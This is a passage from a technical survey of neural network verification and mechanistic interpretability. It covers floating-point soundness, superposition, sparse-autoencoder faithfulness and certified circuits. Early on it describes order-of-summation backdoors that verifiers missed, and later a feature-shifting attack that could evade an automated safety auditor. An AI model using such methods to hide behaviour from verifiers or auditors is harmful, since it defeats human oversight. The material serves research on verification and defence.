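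Some verifiers, such as DeepZ and DeepPoly, guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the resulting interval is guaranteed to contain the real-number result but may not contain the deployed network's output. For example, a computer that adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ gets 512, and interval analysis with this rounding gives exactly [512, 512]. If the computer adds the ones after 2⁵³ instead, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which is outside that interval. An interval analysis that follows this second order gives [0, 1024], which contains both results.

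Hardware and software often change the order of a sum to run faster. Szász and colleagues used sums whose result depends on that order as switches for a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. On a GPU, one version was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one. They tested ten verifier configurations on 100 images. All ten detected the easiest of the three order-based backdoors, and four detected the next. None detected the hardest, or a backdoor that depends on whether the computer uses 32 or 64 bits. The hardest order-based backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried, so in that case the verifiers missed a behaviour that is possible but had not been observed.

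*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, reports wrong answers from verifiers on networks without a planted backdoor. Tsao and Talbot took nine problems from a VNN-COMP benchmark built to test the correctness of verifiers, and switched off the attacks that tools normally run before attempting a proof. Running on a CPU, α,β-CROWN then declared two unsafe networks safe. It made the same mistake on one of them when running on a GPU, and the GPU version of PyRAT made it on both. In the competition, with attacks on, α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark. The paper attributes the errors to rounding but does not rule out other bugs. Rounding is a plausible cause if the networks resemble the 3-SAT construction above, whose output reaches 0 only at isolated points. An error of any size in the wrong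 direction would then hide the violation.

The competition's rules do not specify whether a proof must hold for the deployed network or for an idealised version that computes with exact real numbers. The organisers check a claimed violation by running the network in one particular program, so they test a deployed network. Most "safe" answers, however, are claims about the real-number version.

### What sound arithmetic costs

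Szász and colleagues expect that a practically sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the environment. If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding are fixed and known, interval analysis that uses the same ones is sound. If the order can vary, they suspect that finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results is NP-hard, and they prove that sorting the numbers does not work.

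A sound analysis can use an error bound that holds for every order of addition, without finding the exact extremes. Whatever the order, each of n numbers passes through at most n − 1 additions, each with a relative error of at most 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. The computed sum therefore differs from the true one by at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of the absolute values. For the example with 512 ones, this bound is about 1,026, which is enough to cover both 0 and 512. For a 32-bit layer that adds 1,000 numbers with absolute values totalling 100, the bound is about 0.006 per neuron, and later layers can magnify the error. The bound does not cover lower precision or a different algorithm such as Winograd's.

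Controlled rounding also takes time. According to Tsao and Talbot, PyRAT guarantees floating-point soundness only on a CPU, where it has to keep switching the processor's rounding mode, and it solved one of their nine problems within five minutes. Their own solver, JET, uses controlled rounding on GPUs too. It gave no wrong answers, but it found counterexamples for two problems and timed out on the other seven, so it did not prove any network safe.

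Jia and Rinard discuss solving the verifier's equations in exact rational arithmetic, but the result would hold only for a network that also computes exactly, which common deep learning libraries do not support. They also warn against trying to compensate for numerical error by verifying a slightly larger perturbation than necessary, since the extra margin is not guaranteed to exceed the error.

Quantisation, which restricts a network to coarsely spaced numbers, removes the mismatch. If every activation is a multiple of s₀, every weight a multiple of s₁ and every bias a multiple of s₀s₁, then each exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. The developer has to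 train the network under this restriction, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training far less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

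## Why neurons make poor units of analysis, and whether learned features make better ones

Even if a verifier could compute the exact range of every neuron in GPT-2 over some region of inputs, it is hard to think of a use for the results. An analyst would know, for example, that neuron 1,500 in the fourth layer stays between −0.17 and 3.1 for every input in that region.

A compiler can use the range [5, 15] for x because the program also shows that x indexes an array of 20 elements and that reading past the end is an error. A neuron's range comes with no comparable information about what the neuron represents or which values would be errors.

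### What a program statement offers an analysis

The statement i := i + 3 adds 3 to a counter, whatever the rest of the program contains. A neuron's formula is equally exact, but what its output represents depends on the neurons that supply its inputs and those that use its output. Some neurons have a clear meaning, such as those in an image classifier that respond to curves. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

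A statement also reads only one or two variables, while a neuron in GPT-2 small reads 768. Suppose the neuron's weights are random with a typical size of 1/√768, and each input can vary independently by up to r. The weighted sum can then move by about 22r, although a random change to the inputs typically moves it by only about 0.6r. The larger figure is correct for a single neuron, because the sum does move that far when every input moves by r in the direction given by the sign of its weight. But a neuron with different weights needs a different combination of inputs to reach its extreme, and a box allows all 3,072 neurons in the layer to reach their extremes at the same time.

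Programs come with requirements to check, such as the length of an array. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program that someone has to reverse engineer. But as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* notes, a compiled program once had source code, whereas training turns an objective directly into parameters. So nobody wrote down beforehand what neuron 1,500 should do.

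Errors are also harder to locate in a network than in a program. A program analysis reports the line of a possible out-of-range read, and a programmer can often repair that line alone. A network's mistake on an image comes from weights in every layer, and usually no single weight is wrong. When a network failed gelisam's check, the remedy was to keep training the whole network.

The rules for boxes and zonotopes use only a neuron's formula, so their results soundly cover every behaviour even if the neuron has no clear meaning. But a person can't do much with a sound summary of a part that has no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable if it consists of features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of the other features. They consider this the property that lets people reason about a model without holding all of it in their heads. Since neurons mostly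 lack it, researchers look for other directions in activation space that have it.

### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this sometimes results only from the choice of coordinates. Suppose a layer stores two features f₁ and f₂, each in [0, 1], as h₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, but (h₁ + h₂)/√2 recovers f₁. A box, which bounds each neuron separately, gives [−0.5, 1.5] for this expression. A zonotope gives exactly [0, 1] because it represents linear maps without losing precision.

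Superposition is harder to undo, because the layer has more features than dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours stored in two dimensions, as directions at 120° to one another:

$$w_1 = (1, 0),\qquad w_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad w_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

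The layer's state is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃, with each feature in [0, 1]. To read feature i back, a later neuron computes

$$r_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h).$$

The product of any two different directions is −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, the three products are f₁, −f₁/2 and −f₁/2, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to 0. So every reading is exact when at most one feature is active.

Under that condition, the reachable states form three line segments, from the origin to w₁, w₂ and w₃. Any convex set that contains these segments also contains the triangle between their ends, including the midpoint of w₁ and w₂, which is (1/4, √3/4). No input produces this point, where r₁ and r₂ are both 0.25. Convex domains therefore cannot express that at most one feature is active. Mao and colleagues' counterexample has the same problem, but they built that network for the purpose, whereas here the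 problem follows directly from how the layer stores its features.

The usual domains are less precise than the triangle. A zonotope with a separate noise symbol for each feature is a regular hexagon that includes −w₃, where r₁ and r₂ are both 0.5. The smallest box around the segments also contains this point.

Convexity would matter less if each feature had its own dimension. The set would still contain a midpoint at which two features are half active, but each reading would still equal its feature. In two dimensions, the reading is right only because the other features are off. If an analysis only bounds each feature to [0, 1], it has to allow all three to be 1, in which case they cancel and h and every reading are 0. The computed range for the error r₁ − f₁ is therefore [−1, 0], although the actual error is always 0. The tightest convex description of the features adds the constraint f₁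 + f₂ + f₃ ≤ 1, which narrows the range only to [−1/3, 0].

A threshold can repair some of this. If the later neurons subtract 0.25 before the ReLU, r₁ and r₂ can't both be positive anywhere in the triangle, because w₁ · h + w₂ · h = −w₃ · h, which is at most 0.5 there. But a fully active feature then reads 0.75, and one below 0.25 becomes 0. The hexagon and the box would require a threshold of 0.5. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that trained toy models also learn small negative biases, which suppress interference in actual runs.

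### The cost of keeping the exclusion

An analyst can preserve the constraint that at most one feature is active by splitting the set into cases. Each of the three segments is a zonotope with a single symbol, and analysing them separately is exact. A sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with 24,576 features would need 24,576 cases, or about 302 million if two features may be active at once. With 74 active features, a realistic number for that autoencoder, there are about 10²¹⁷ combinations.

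Many properties need far fewer cases. Two cases are enough to prove that r₁ and r₂ are never both positive. If feature 1 is off, w₁ · h is −(f₂ + f₃)/2, so r₁ is 0. If feature 1 is on, the other two are off, so r₂ is 0. Branch and bound can find such splits as needed, but a property that depends on many exclusions may need exponentially many cases.

A non-convex domain could instead keep the equations f₁f₂ = 0, f₁f₃ = 0 and f₂f₃ = 0. For 24,576 features that means 302 million equations, one per pair. Storing them is easier than computing bounds from them, which is NP-hard in general. If two features add up to 1 and can't both be active, one must be 1 and the other 0, so the pair works as a true-or-false variable. Clauses become linear inequalities, so the problem can again encode 3-SAT.

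The analyst also has to prove that the exclusion holds, whereas the example assumes it. In a trained network, an exclusion between features follows from the earlier layers and the permitted inputs, and it isn't explicit in the weights.

The exclusion may not hold strictly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee for n features, each either 0 or 1, represented in d dimensions. If features are active at random and the expected number of active features is at most of order d/log n, ReLU readings identify them with high probability. A guarantee that the readings are right for every combination of active features covers only about √d of them at a time, even with the best arrangement of directions.

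Interference explains the difference. Among 24,576 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.036. Suppose every pair overlaps by only that much and 74 features are active, each with activation 1. If the contributions of the other 73 to one feature's reading have random signs, they add up to about 0.3, which a threshold can remove. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 2.6, more than the feature's own contribution. A network can work well without handling these same-sign combinations, but a sound analysis has to cover them unless it can prove that they don't occur.

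### Sparse features as units

A sparse autoencoder tries to give each feature its own coordinate again. From a state h, it computes

$$z = \varphi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ĥ should be close to h, and φ is a ReLU or a similar function that sets most entries of z to 0. The entries of z are the features. A transcoder has the same form but replaces a computation. It takes the input of a block of neuron layers, called an MLP, and predicts the block's output. In both cases, researchers usually have another language model label each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

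These features seem to offer much of what neurons lack, since they have labels and only a few are active on any given input. But an analysis deals with sets of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted the active features in an autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6. On an unmodified sentence, an average of 74 of the 24,576 features were active. Over a box that contained the states for paraphrases of the sentence, 8,433 were active somewhere, so an analysis of the box has to track about a third of the features. Each feature is also still computed from all 768 coordinates of the state.

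The labels are uncertain too. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Ladner and Althoff cite a result in which autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model received about the same scores for their labels as those trained on a real one. They also cite a case where two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. An autoencoder can also split one feature of the network into several. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of "feature" without committing to any, so there is no agreed standard for checking a dictionary.

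*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to build a predictive stand-in for a language model. It draws on statistical generalisation bounds, which limit the average error on new data from the same source. An average can hide large errors on rare inputs, which are the inputs an attacker looks for.

### Paraphrases that change the features

Ladner and Althoff tested how stable the features are when the wording of a sentence changes but its meaning should not. They chose a target word in each sentence and made changes of three sizes to the text. The smallest replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. The next replaced every content word before the target, and the largest had a language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features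 in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features have an index of 10/30, or 0.33.

The table gives the index for the worst layer of each model, with the average over all layers in brackets. The models have between 124 million and 2.6 billion parameters, so they are small by current standards.

| Replacement | Model | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
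|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | GPT-2 | 0.27 (0.37) | 0.06 (0.18) | 0.05 (0.13) |
| Autoencoder | Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 (0.78) | 0.35 (0.59) | 0.33 (0.54) |
| Autoencoder | Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 (0.69) | 0.30 (0.49) | 0.30 (0.44) |
| Autoencoder | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 (0.66) | 0.26 (0.45) | 0.33 (0.42) |
| Autoencoder | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 (0.49) | 0.18 (0.29) | 0.12 (0.20) |
| Transcoder | GPT-2 | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.45 (0.62) | 0.38 (0.54) |
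| Transcoder | Gemma 2 2B | 0.46 (0.57) | 0.20 (0.33) | 0.20 (0.31) |
| Transcoder | Gemma 3 1B | 0.47 (0.67) | 0.18 (0.42) | 0.20 (0.38) |
| Transcoder | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 (0.64) | 0.25 (0.40) | 0.21 (0.35) |

The overlap falls in every model. Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops of 73% after one synonym substitution and 95% after a full rephrasing, but both figures come from the GPT-2 autoencoder, which did worst. The other replacements kept an index of at least 0.37 after one synonym substitution. Transcoders did better than autoencoders on GPT-2 and worse on Gemma 2.

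To get these numbers, Ladner and Althoff ran the model on the paraphrases, recorded the state at the target word, and enclosed these states in a box. They then used gradient search to find the point in the box that changed the features most. With two states, the convex hull is only a line segment, but the box has that segment as its diagonal and can extend in all 768 dimensions. Like the midpoint in the triangle, the point they find may be one that no sentence produces.

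This also applies to their opening example, a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B had biological labels, which an automated auditor might use to block the request. The permitted changes include replacing "someone" with "somebody". After the attack, all four biological features had left the top eight, replaced by features with labels such as professional accountability. But it was the search inside the box that removed them, so the example doesn't show that "somebody" would fool an auditor, only that no proof covering the whole box can guarantee that those features stay in the top eight.

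### The certified gap

A feature list can also be stable for a bad reason. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a replacement whose large biases keep the same harmless features active on every input. Its Jaccard index is always 1, and it reveals nothing about the model. They therefore also measure how closely the replacement follows the model. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on a set H if

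$$\max_i\,\big|h_i - \mathrm{SAE}(h)_i\big| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } h \in H.$$

A transcoder's output can be compared with that of the MLP it replaces. This gives the transcoder a specification, which neurons lack. The specification comes from the model, so nobody has to say what any feature means.

To bound the difference, the verifier runs the model's part and its replacement on the same zonotope and subtracts the results. It subtracts the linear parts before computing an interval, so changes that both share cancel, as in x − x. The replacement has only one nonlinear layer, between two linear ones, so once the analysis has a linear approximation for each feature, it can multiply the three layers into a single 768 × 768 matrix instead of building a zonotope in 24,576 dimensions. Ladner and Althoff checked the soundness of these extra steps with the proof assistant Lean. The verifier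 searches for the smallest δ that it can prove, and gradient attacks give a lower bound on the true δ. The median time per sentence and layer was about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

In GPT-2's layer 1, the autoencoder's certified gap was typically below 1, about as much as the model's own state changed under adversarial inputs. The gap grew in later layers, but so did the lower limit from the attacks, so loose bounds can't fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the replacements for later layers are arguably too unfaithful to interpret. The gaps were generally larger for transcoders, which have to approximate a computation instead of reconstructing their input.

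Some autoencoder designs are also harder to verify. The Llama autoencoder keeps only the 32 largest of its 131,072 features. Whether a feature is kept depends on all the others, so the analysis computes a range for the cut-off and leaves a feature undecided if its own range overlaps it. At layer 1, one synonym left 5,336 features undecided, and a full rephrasing left 131,037. The Gemma autoencoders use an activation function that jumps from 0 to a threshold, and a zonotope has to cover every value in between.

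### Training for a smaller gap

Ladner and Althoff then further trained the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6 with a loss that also penalises the size of the computed difference set. This reduced the certified gap by about 90%. It also left fewer features active, an average of 13.9 instead of 74.4, although the loss did not penalise density.

The median certified gap after training was still 50.5, which implies about 500 before training. The paraphrase boxes had a median radius of only 0.69, so a function that always returned the centre of the box would typically stay within 0.69 of the state. That function couldn't replace the autoencoder, because it would need a different centre for each sentence, but the comparison shows how little a bound of 50.5 guarantees about the effect of a paraphrase.

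Tests with boxes of equal width in all coordinates suggest where the remaining gap comes from. The table gives the median certified gap.

| Radius | Original autoencoder | Trained on attacks | Trained with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

At a radius of 0.01, training made the gap almost three times as large. The inputs hardly vary there, so most of the 30.4 is probably error on the original sentence. The training seems to have exchanged accuracy on ordinary text for smaller errors under perturbation, and Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that reconstruction of clean sentences became slightly worse. (The paraphrase boxes gave a smaller gap than a uniform radius of 0.1, presumably because 0.69 is the radius in the widest coordinate and most coordinates varied much less.)

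Even after training, the verifier could guarantee only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features, a Jaccard index of 0.05 to 0.08. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model. GPT-2 changes its next-token prediction on 21% of single-synonym paraphrases, so a faithful replacement should not always keep its features either. This is a fair point, but the prediction stays the same on the other 79%, so the model's fragility may not explain why 17 or 18 of the 20 features have no guarantee.

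The test itself may be part of the cause. It guarantees that a feature is in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others have an upper bound at or above its lower bound. Suppose two features compute h + 1 and h, with h in [−1, 1]. Their ranges, [0, 2] and [−1, 1], overlap, but the first is always larger. So the condition, which Ladner and Althoff present as exact, can miss features that always rank high enough. Bounding the difference between each pair of features would fix this and could only raise the number guaranteed. For 20 features, 24,576 rivals and 768 coordinates, this takes about 380 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

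### Chaining the blocks

Each of these certificates covers only one layer. To cover a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose chaining them by requiring the outputs of each block to lie inside the input set assumed for the next. For the first input set, they take the convex hull of the vectors of each token's permitted synonyms and let the tokens vary independently, so the set contains every combination of synonyms. If each block's outputs meet this requirement and every block's gap is small, the replacements are faithful at every layer for every permitted paraphrase.

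The layer results can't yet be chained together. Propagating the first set through the attention layers and MLPs often gives sets too loose to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff built the later input sets from samples. They ran paraphrases through the model and drew a box around the recorded states. The layer results are sound for states inside these boxes, but a paraphrase outside the sample may produce a state outside them. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for chaining.

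The boxes could be enlarged, but the gap grows much faster than the box. In the table above, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median gap of the verifier-trained autoencoder from 94.6 to 18,102. As with Cheng and Yan's stored sets, enlarging one box can force changes further down the chain, though a more precise analysis of a block may avoid this. Ladner and Althoff also suggest retraining the model's own blocks for robustness, which goes further than retraining the replacements. A tighter output set from one block then allows a smaller input set for the next, so improvements can spread down the chain. Ladner and Althoff expect a combination of these steps to close the gap but haven't shown it.

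Even if the chain were closed, an auditor who reads the replacement's features could miss a dangerous concept. Ladner and Althoff point out that a faithful replacement may have no feature for that concept.

### The dispute over specifications

The gap δ is a specification about the network alone, but most of what people want from a safety proof concerns the world, such as assurance that a system won't help anyone build a biological weapon. Tegmark and Omohundro have argued for AI systems that carry proofs of such properties. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs for this purpose, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each has a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within the model.

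Andrew Dickson has criticised these proposals on practical grounds. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world isn't one. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars rover used formal verification to check landing software, but their proof did not show whether the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

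Dickson's objection is stronger for specifications of harm. Specifying which DNA sequences are dangerous would require predicting what a new virus does in a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only a single minimal cell for 20 simulated minutes. For misinformation, it isn't even clear what to specify, because an authentic photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. Dickson also doubts that people could confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them or a chatbot they use remotely.

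A published defence of guaranteed safe AI replies that a model of the world can be sound without being exact. For example, the model could include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, and monitors can switch to a safe fallback if observations contradict it. The specification can also be conservative. For viruses, the defence suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but would not require simulating a body. A system could also have a simple backup controller, so that the proof only has to show the backup can always take over in time.

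Static analysis uses this strategy, and it answers Dickson's demand for precise simulation. But it doesn't show that anyone can build a sound model of how all these proteins interact. A model with one wrong assumption about binding would be as unsound as the interval [0, 9] in the University of Washington's slides, and harder to correct. Other critics have asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like, and whether any demonstration exists.

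The two sides are closer on language models than their general positions suggest. The defence concedes that guaranteed safe AI isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. It also largely agrees with another critic that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, and says that its guarantees concern the world model, not the weights. So neither side expects anyone to prove a language model harmless from its weights.

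Someone analyzing a network's parts can still prove statements about quantities the network computes, such as the size of a gap or the order of two scores. People are tempted to read more into such proofs when they involve sparse features. Suppose a better verifier proved that Gemma's feature for cellular processes and molecular biology stays active for every paraphrase of the request about culturing a sample. The proof would be about a number that the autoencoder computes, and that number's connection to biology would still rest on a label that another language model wrote after reading examples.

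## Certifying circuits and explanations

Unlike a neuron, a circuit comes with a claim that an analyst can try to prove, which is that the circuit alone does what the whole network does on some task. Researchers usually test this claim by patching. They set every component outside the circuit to a fixed value, such as zero or the component's average, and compare the circuit's outputs with the whole network's on some examples.

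Testing a circuit on examples can miss inputs where it disagrees with the full network. Suppose a network computes h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), and the proposed circuit is h₁ alone, with h₂ patched to 0. The circuit and the network agree on every example with x between 0 and 1. At x = 1.1 they differ by 0.1, and the difference grows with x.

### Running the network and the circuit together

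Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this comparison to a verifier. They call a circuit input-robust on a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \in Z,$$

where f_G is the whole network and f_C is the circuit with everything else patched. Verifiers expect a single network, so they copy the circuit, place the copy beside the original and feed both the same input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two sets of outputs.

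Whatever the network and the circuit share cancels, as with Ladner and Althoff's replacements. In the example, with x in [0, 1.1], separate intervals for the network and the circuit allow a difference from −1.1 to 1.2. Linear bounds on the combined network cancel h₁ and leave only h₂, which gives the exact range [0, 0.1].

Patching with zero is a separate weakness, because a component may never output zero in an actual run. A circuit is patching-robust if its output at certain reference inputs stays within δ of the network's, whatever values the components outside the circuit take when the network runs on inputs in Z. To check this, Hadad and colleagues give the network and the circuit separate inputs and use the outside components' values from the network's run as the patching values in the circuit. In the example, h₂ takes values in [0, 0.1], so at the reference input x = 1 the circuit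 outputs between 1 and 1.1, while the network outputs 1.

Their experiments used image classifiers from the verification literature, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The search starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, restoring it if the circuit no longer meets the tolerance. One version checks the tolerance on sampled inputs, and the other checks it with the verifier. The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other three datasets. GTSRB contains traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains runway images taken from a taxiing aircraft. The table gives averages over 100 searches.

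| Dataset | Circuit size, sampling | Of these, input-robust | Circuit size, verifier | Time with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the circuits in the verifier's column are input-robust by design, because the search removes a component only when the verifier can prove the removal safe. The guarantee made the circuits only 2% to 26% larger, but the searches took minutes instead of less than a second. If the verifier can't prove that a removal is safe, the search keeps the component, so loose bounds make a circuit larger without invalidating the guarantee.

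Results for patched values were similar. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zero-patching were patching-robust, as were between 33% and 63% of those found by patching with averages. The certified circuits were about the same size, and smaller on MNIST, averaging 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for zero-patching. Certified circuits can be smaller because neither requirement implies the other. A search that patches with zero has to keep the circuit working at zero, even if the network never produces that value.

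### Searching the lattice of subgraphs

A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible circuits. Ordered by inclusion, they form a lattice with the whole network at the top, union as the join and intersection as the meet. No descending chain has more than n steps, so a search that only removes components always ends as long as each call to the verifier does. A time limit on each call ensures this. Trying to remove each component once takes n calls. Repeating the passes until no single removal succeeds takes at most n(n + 1)/2 calls, or 210 for 20 components.

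The final circuit is a fixed point, since another pass would leave it unchanged. But unlike in Kildall's algorithm, the order of the steps affects the result. If two components do the same job and the network needs only one, the search removes whichever it tries first and keeps the other.

The search can also stop far too early. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with two input bits and six parts, whose outputs it combines by XOR (the result is 1 if an odd number of the parts output 1):

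$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The equal parts cancel in pairs, so the network outputs x₂. The search can remove v₆, because it is always 0. After that, removing v₁ changes the output to 0, and removing any other part leaves the part equal to it uncancelled. The search therefore stops with five parts, although v₁ alone would give the same output. To get further, it would have to remove v₂ and v₃ at once.

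The paper distinguishes four strengths of minimality. A circuit is quasi-minimal if removing some particular component breaks it, and locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no smaller circuit works. The five-part circuit is locally minimal but not subset-minimal. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither part is enough alone, but it is not cardinally minimal, because the smaller circuit {v₁} also works.

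*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) proves that in transformers, also, the effect of changing one edge can depend on another edge that enters the same component, so a method cannot always score edges independently.

The one-at-a-time search gives a subset-minimal circuit if the test for faithfulness is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case, if removing a component makes the circuit unfaithful, removing it later, when the circuit is smaller, would too, so a single pass is enough. The test isn't monotone in the XOR example, because {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not.

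Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotone under three conditions. The test must require both input-robustness and patching-robustness, the patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of component values from different inputs must be a combination that the network can produce on a single input. The last condition is demanding. If h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), for example, each neuron can output 1, but not both for the same x.

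An analyst can avoid this problem by letting each component outside the circuit take any value in its own interval, as computed by a box analysis of the network. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces an arbitrary value from its interval with the value it computes, which lies in the same interval, so the earlier guarantee still holds. However, this test is stricter, and no circuit that leaves out any of the first five parts of the XOR example would pass. For instance, v₂ and v₃ could take different values, which would flip the output of {v₁}. The search would still return five parts, which would now be the correct answer because the new test rejects {v₁}.

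Monotonicity also helps to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the whole network breaks faithfulness. Under monotonicity, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest selection that meets this condition is a cardinally minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues collected the blocking sets with up to three members and used a solver to find the smallest selection that includes a member of each. The size of this selection is a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search had already found a circuit of that size, which proves that no smaller circuit exists.

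### How hard the search is

Even deciding whether a single neuron can be removed is hard in general. The 3-SAT network from the section on the cost of exact answers has an output o that reaches 0 if the formula has a solution. If the formula has none, o is at least 1 everywhere, provided that each clause uses three different variables. In that case, rounding every input to 0 or 1 leaves some clause false. Before rounding, the values of that clause's three literals equalled the penalties of their variables. If these values add up to s, the clause contributes at least 1 − s and the penalties contribute at least s, so o is at least 1.

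Now suppose we add a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − o). If the formula has no solution, this neuron always outputs 0, so removing it changes nothing. If there is a solution, the neuron outputs 1 at that solution. A fast method for deciding whether a neuron is removable would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

There are also 2ⁿ circuits to choose from. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) classified many versions of the problem on ordinary feedforward networks and found that many are intractable, even when an approximate answer would do. According to Hadad and colleagues, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham also showed that a weaker goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, takes only about log n faithfulness checks, because a binary search can find a point in a fixed order of removals where the circuit stops being faithful. For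 1,000 components that is about 10 checks, although each may be slow. In a 2023 talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij had already presented proofs that understanding circuits is hard and cannot be approximated efficiently.

The problem is harder still for networks with feedback. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) considers the task of finding the smallest set of neurons that still produces a behaviour when all the others are switched off. This task is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It is also PSPACE-hard to find a set within a factor of about log N of the smallest, where N is the size of the circuit.

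These theorems are about worst cases, so they are consistent with the searches in the table above, which finished within an hour on average. But they make it unlikely that any method will be both fast and exact on every network.

### A circuit built to be verified

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved properties of a circuit in a language model the size of GPT-2 small. The task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The proofs compare only the scores of these two tokens, on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and cover four properties:

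- Equivalence: on every prompt, the circuit picks the same mark as a short reference program.
- Invariance: changes to a prompt that are irrelevant to the task don't change the circuit's choice.
- Edge necessity: for each edge in the circuit, there is a prompt on which deleting that edge changes the choice.
- Robustness: the choice stays the same if every coordinate of the final residual stream vector moves by up to 0.01.

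Somani first looked for such a circuit in a trained model. To make verification easier, he had replaced softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative that can set attention weights to exactly 0. He had also replaced GPT-2's activation function with a piecewise-linear one, and removed all 25 normalisation steps by further training, with little loss in language modelling performance. He used one set of prompts to choose a circuit and a fresh set to test it. Whenever a circuit failed, he added the test prompts to the first set and wrote new ones.

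The circuits were nearly exact but kept failing on new prompts. On a second task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, the first circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts and the second on 255 of 256. The third was right on all 512, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads, so the search had localised almost nothing. A quote circuit with only 17 edges was right on 511 of 512. Both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference between their circuits comes from how this model happened to learn them.

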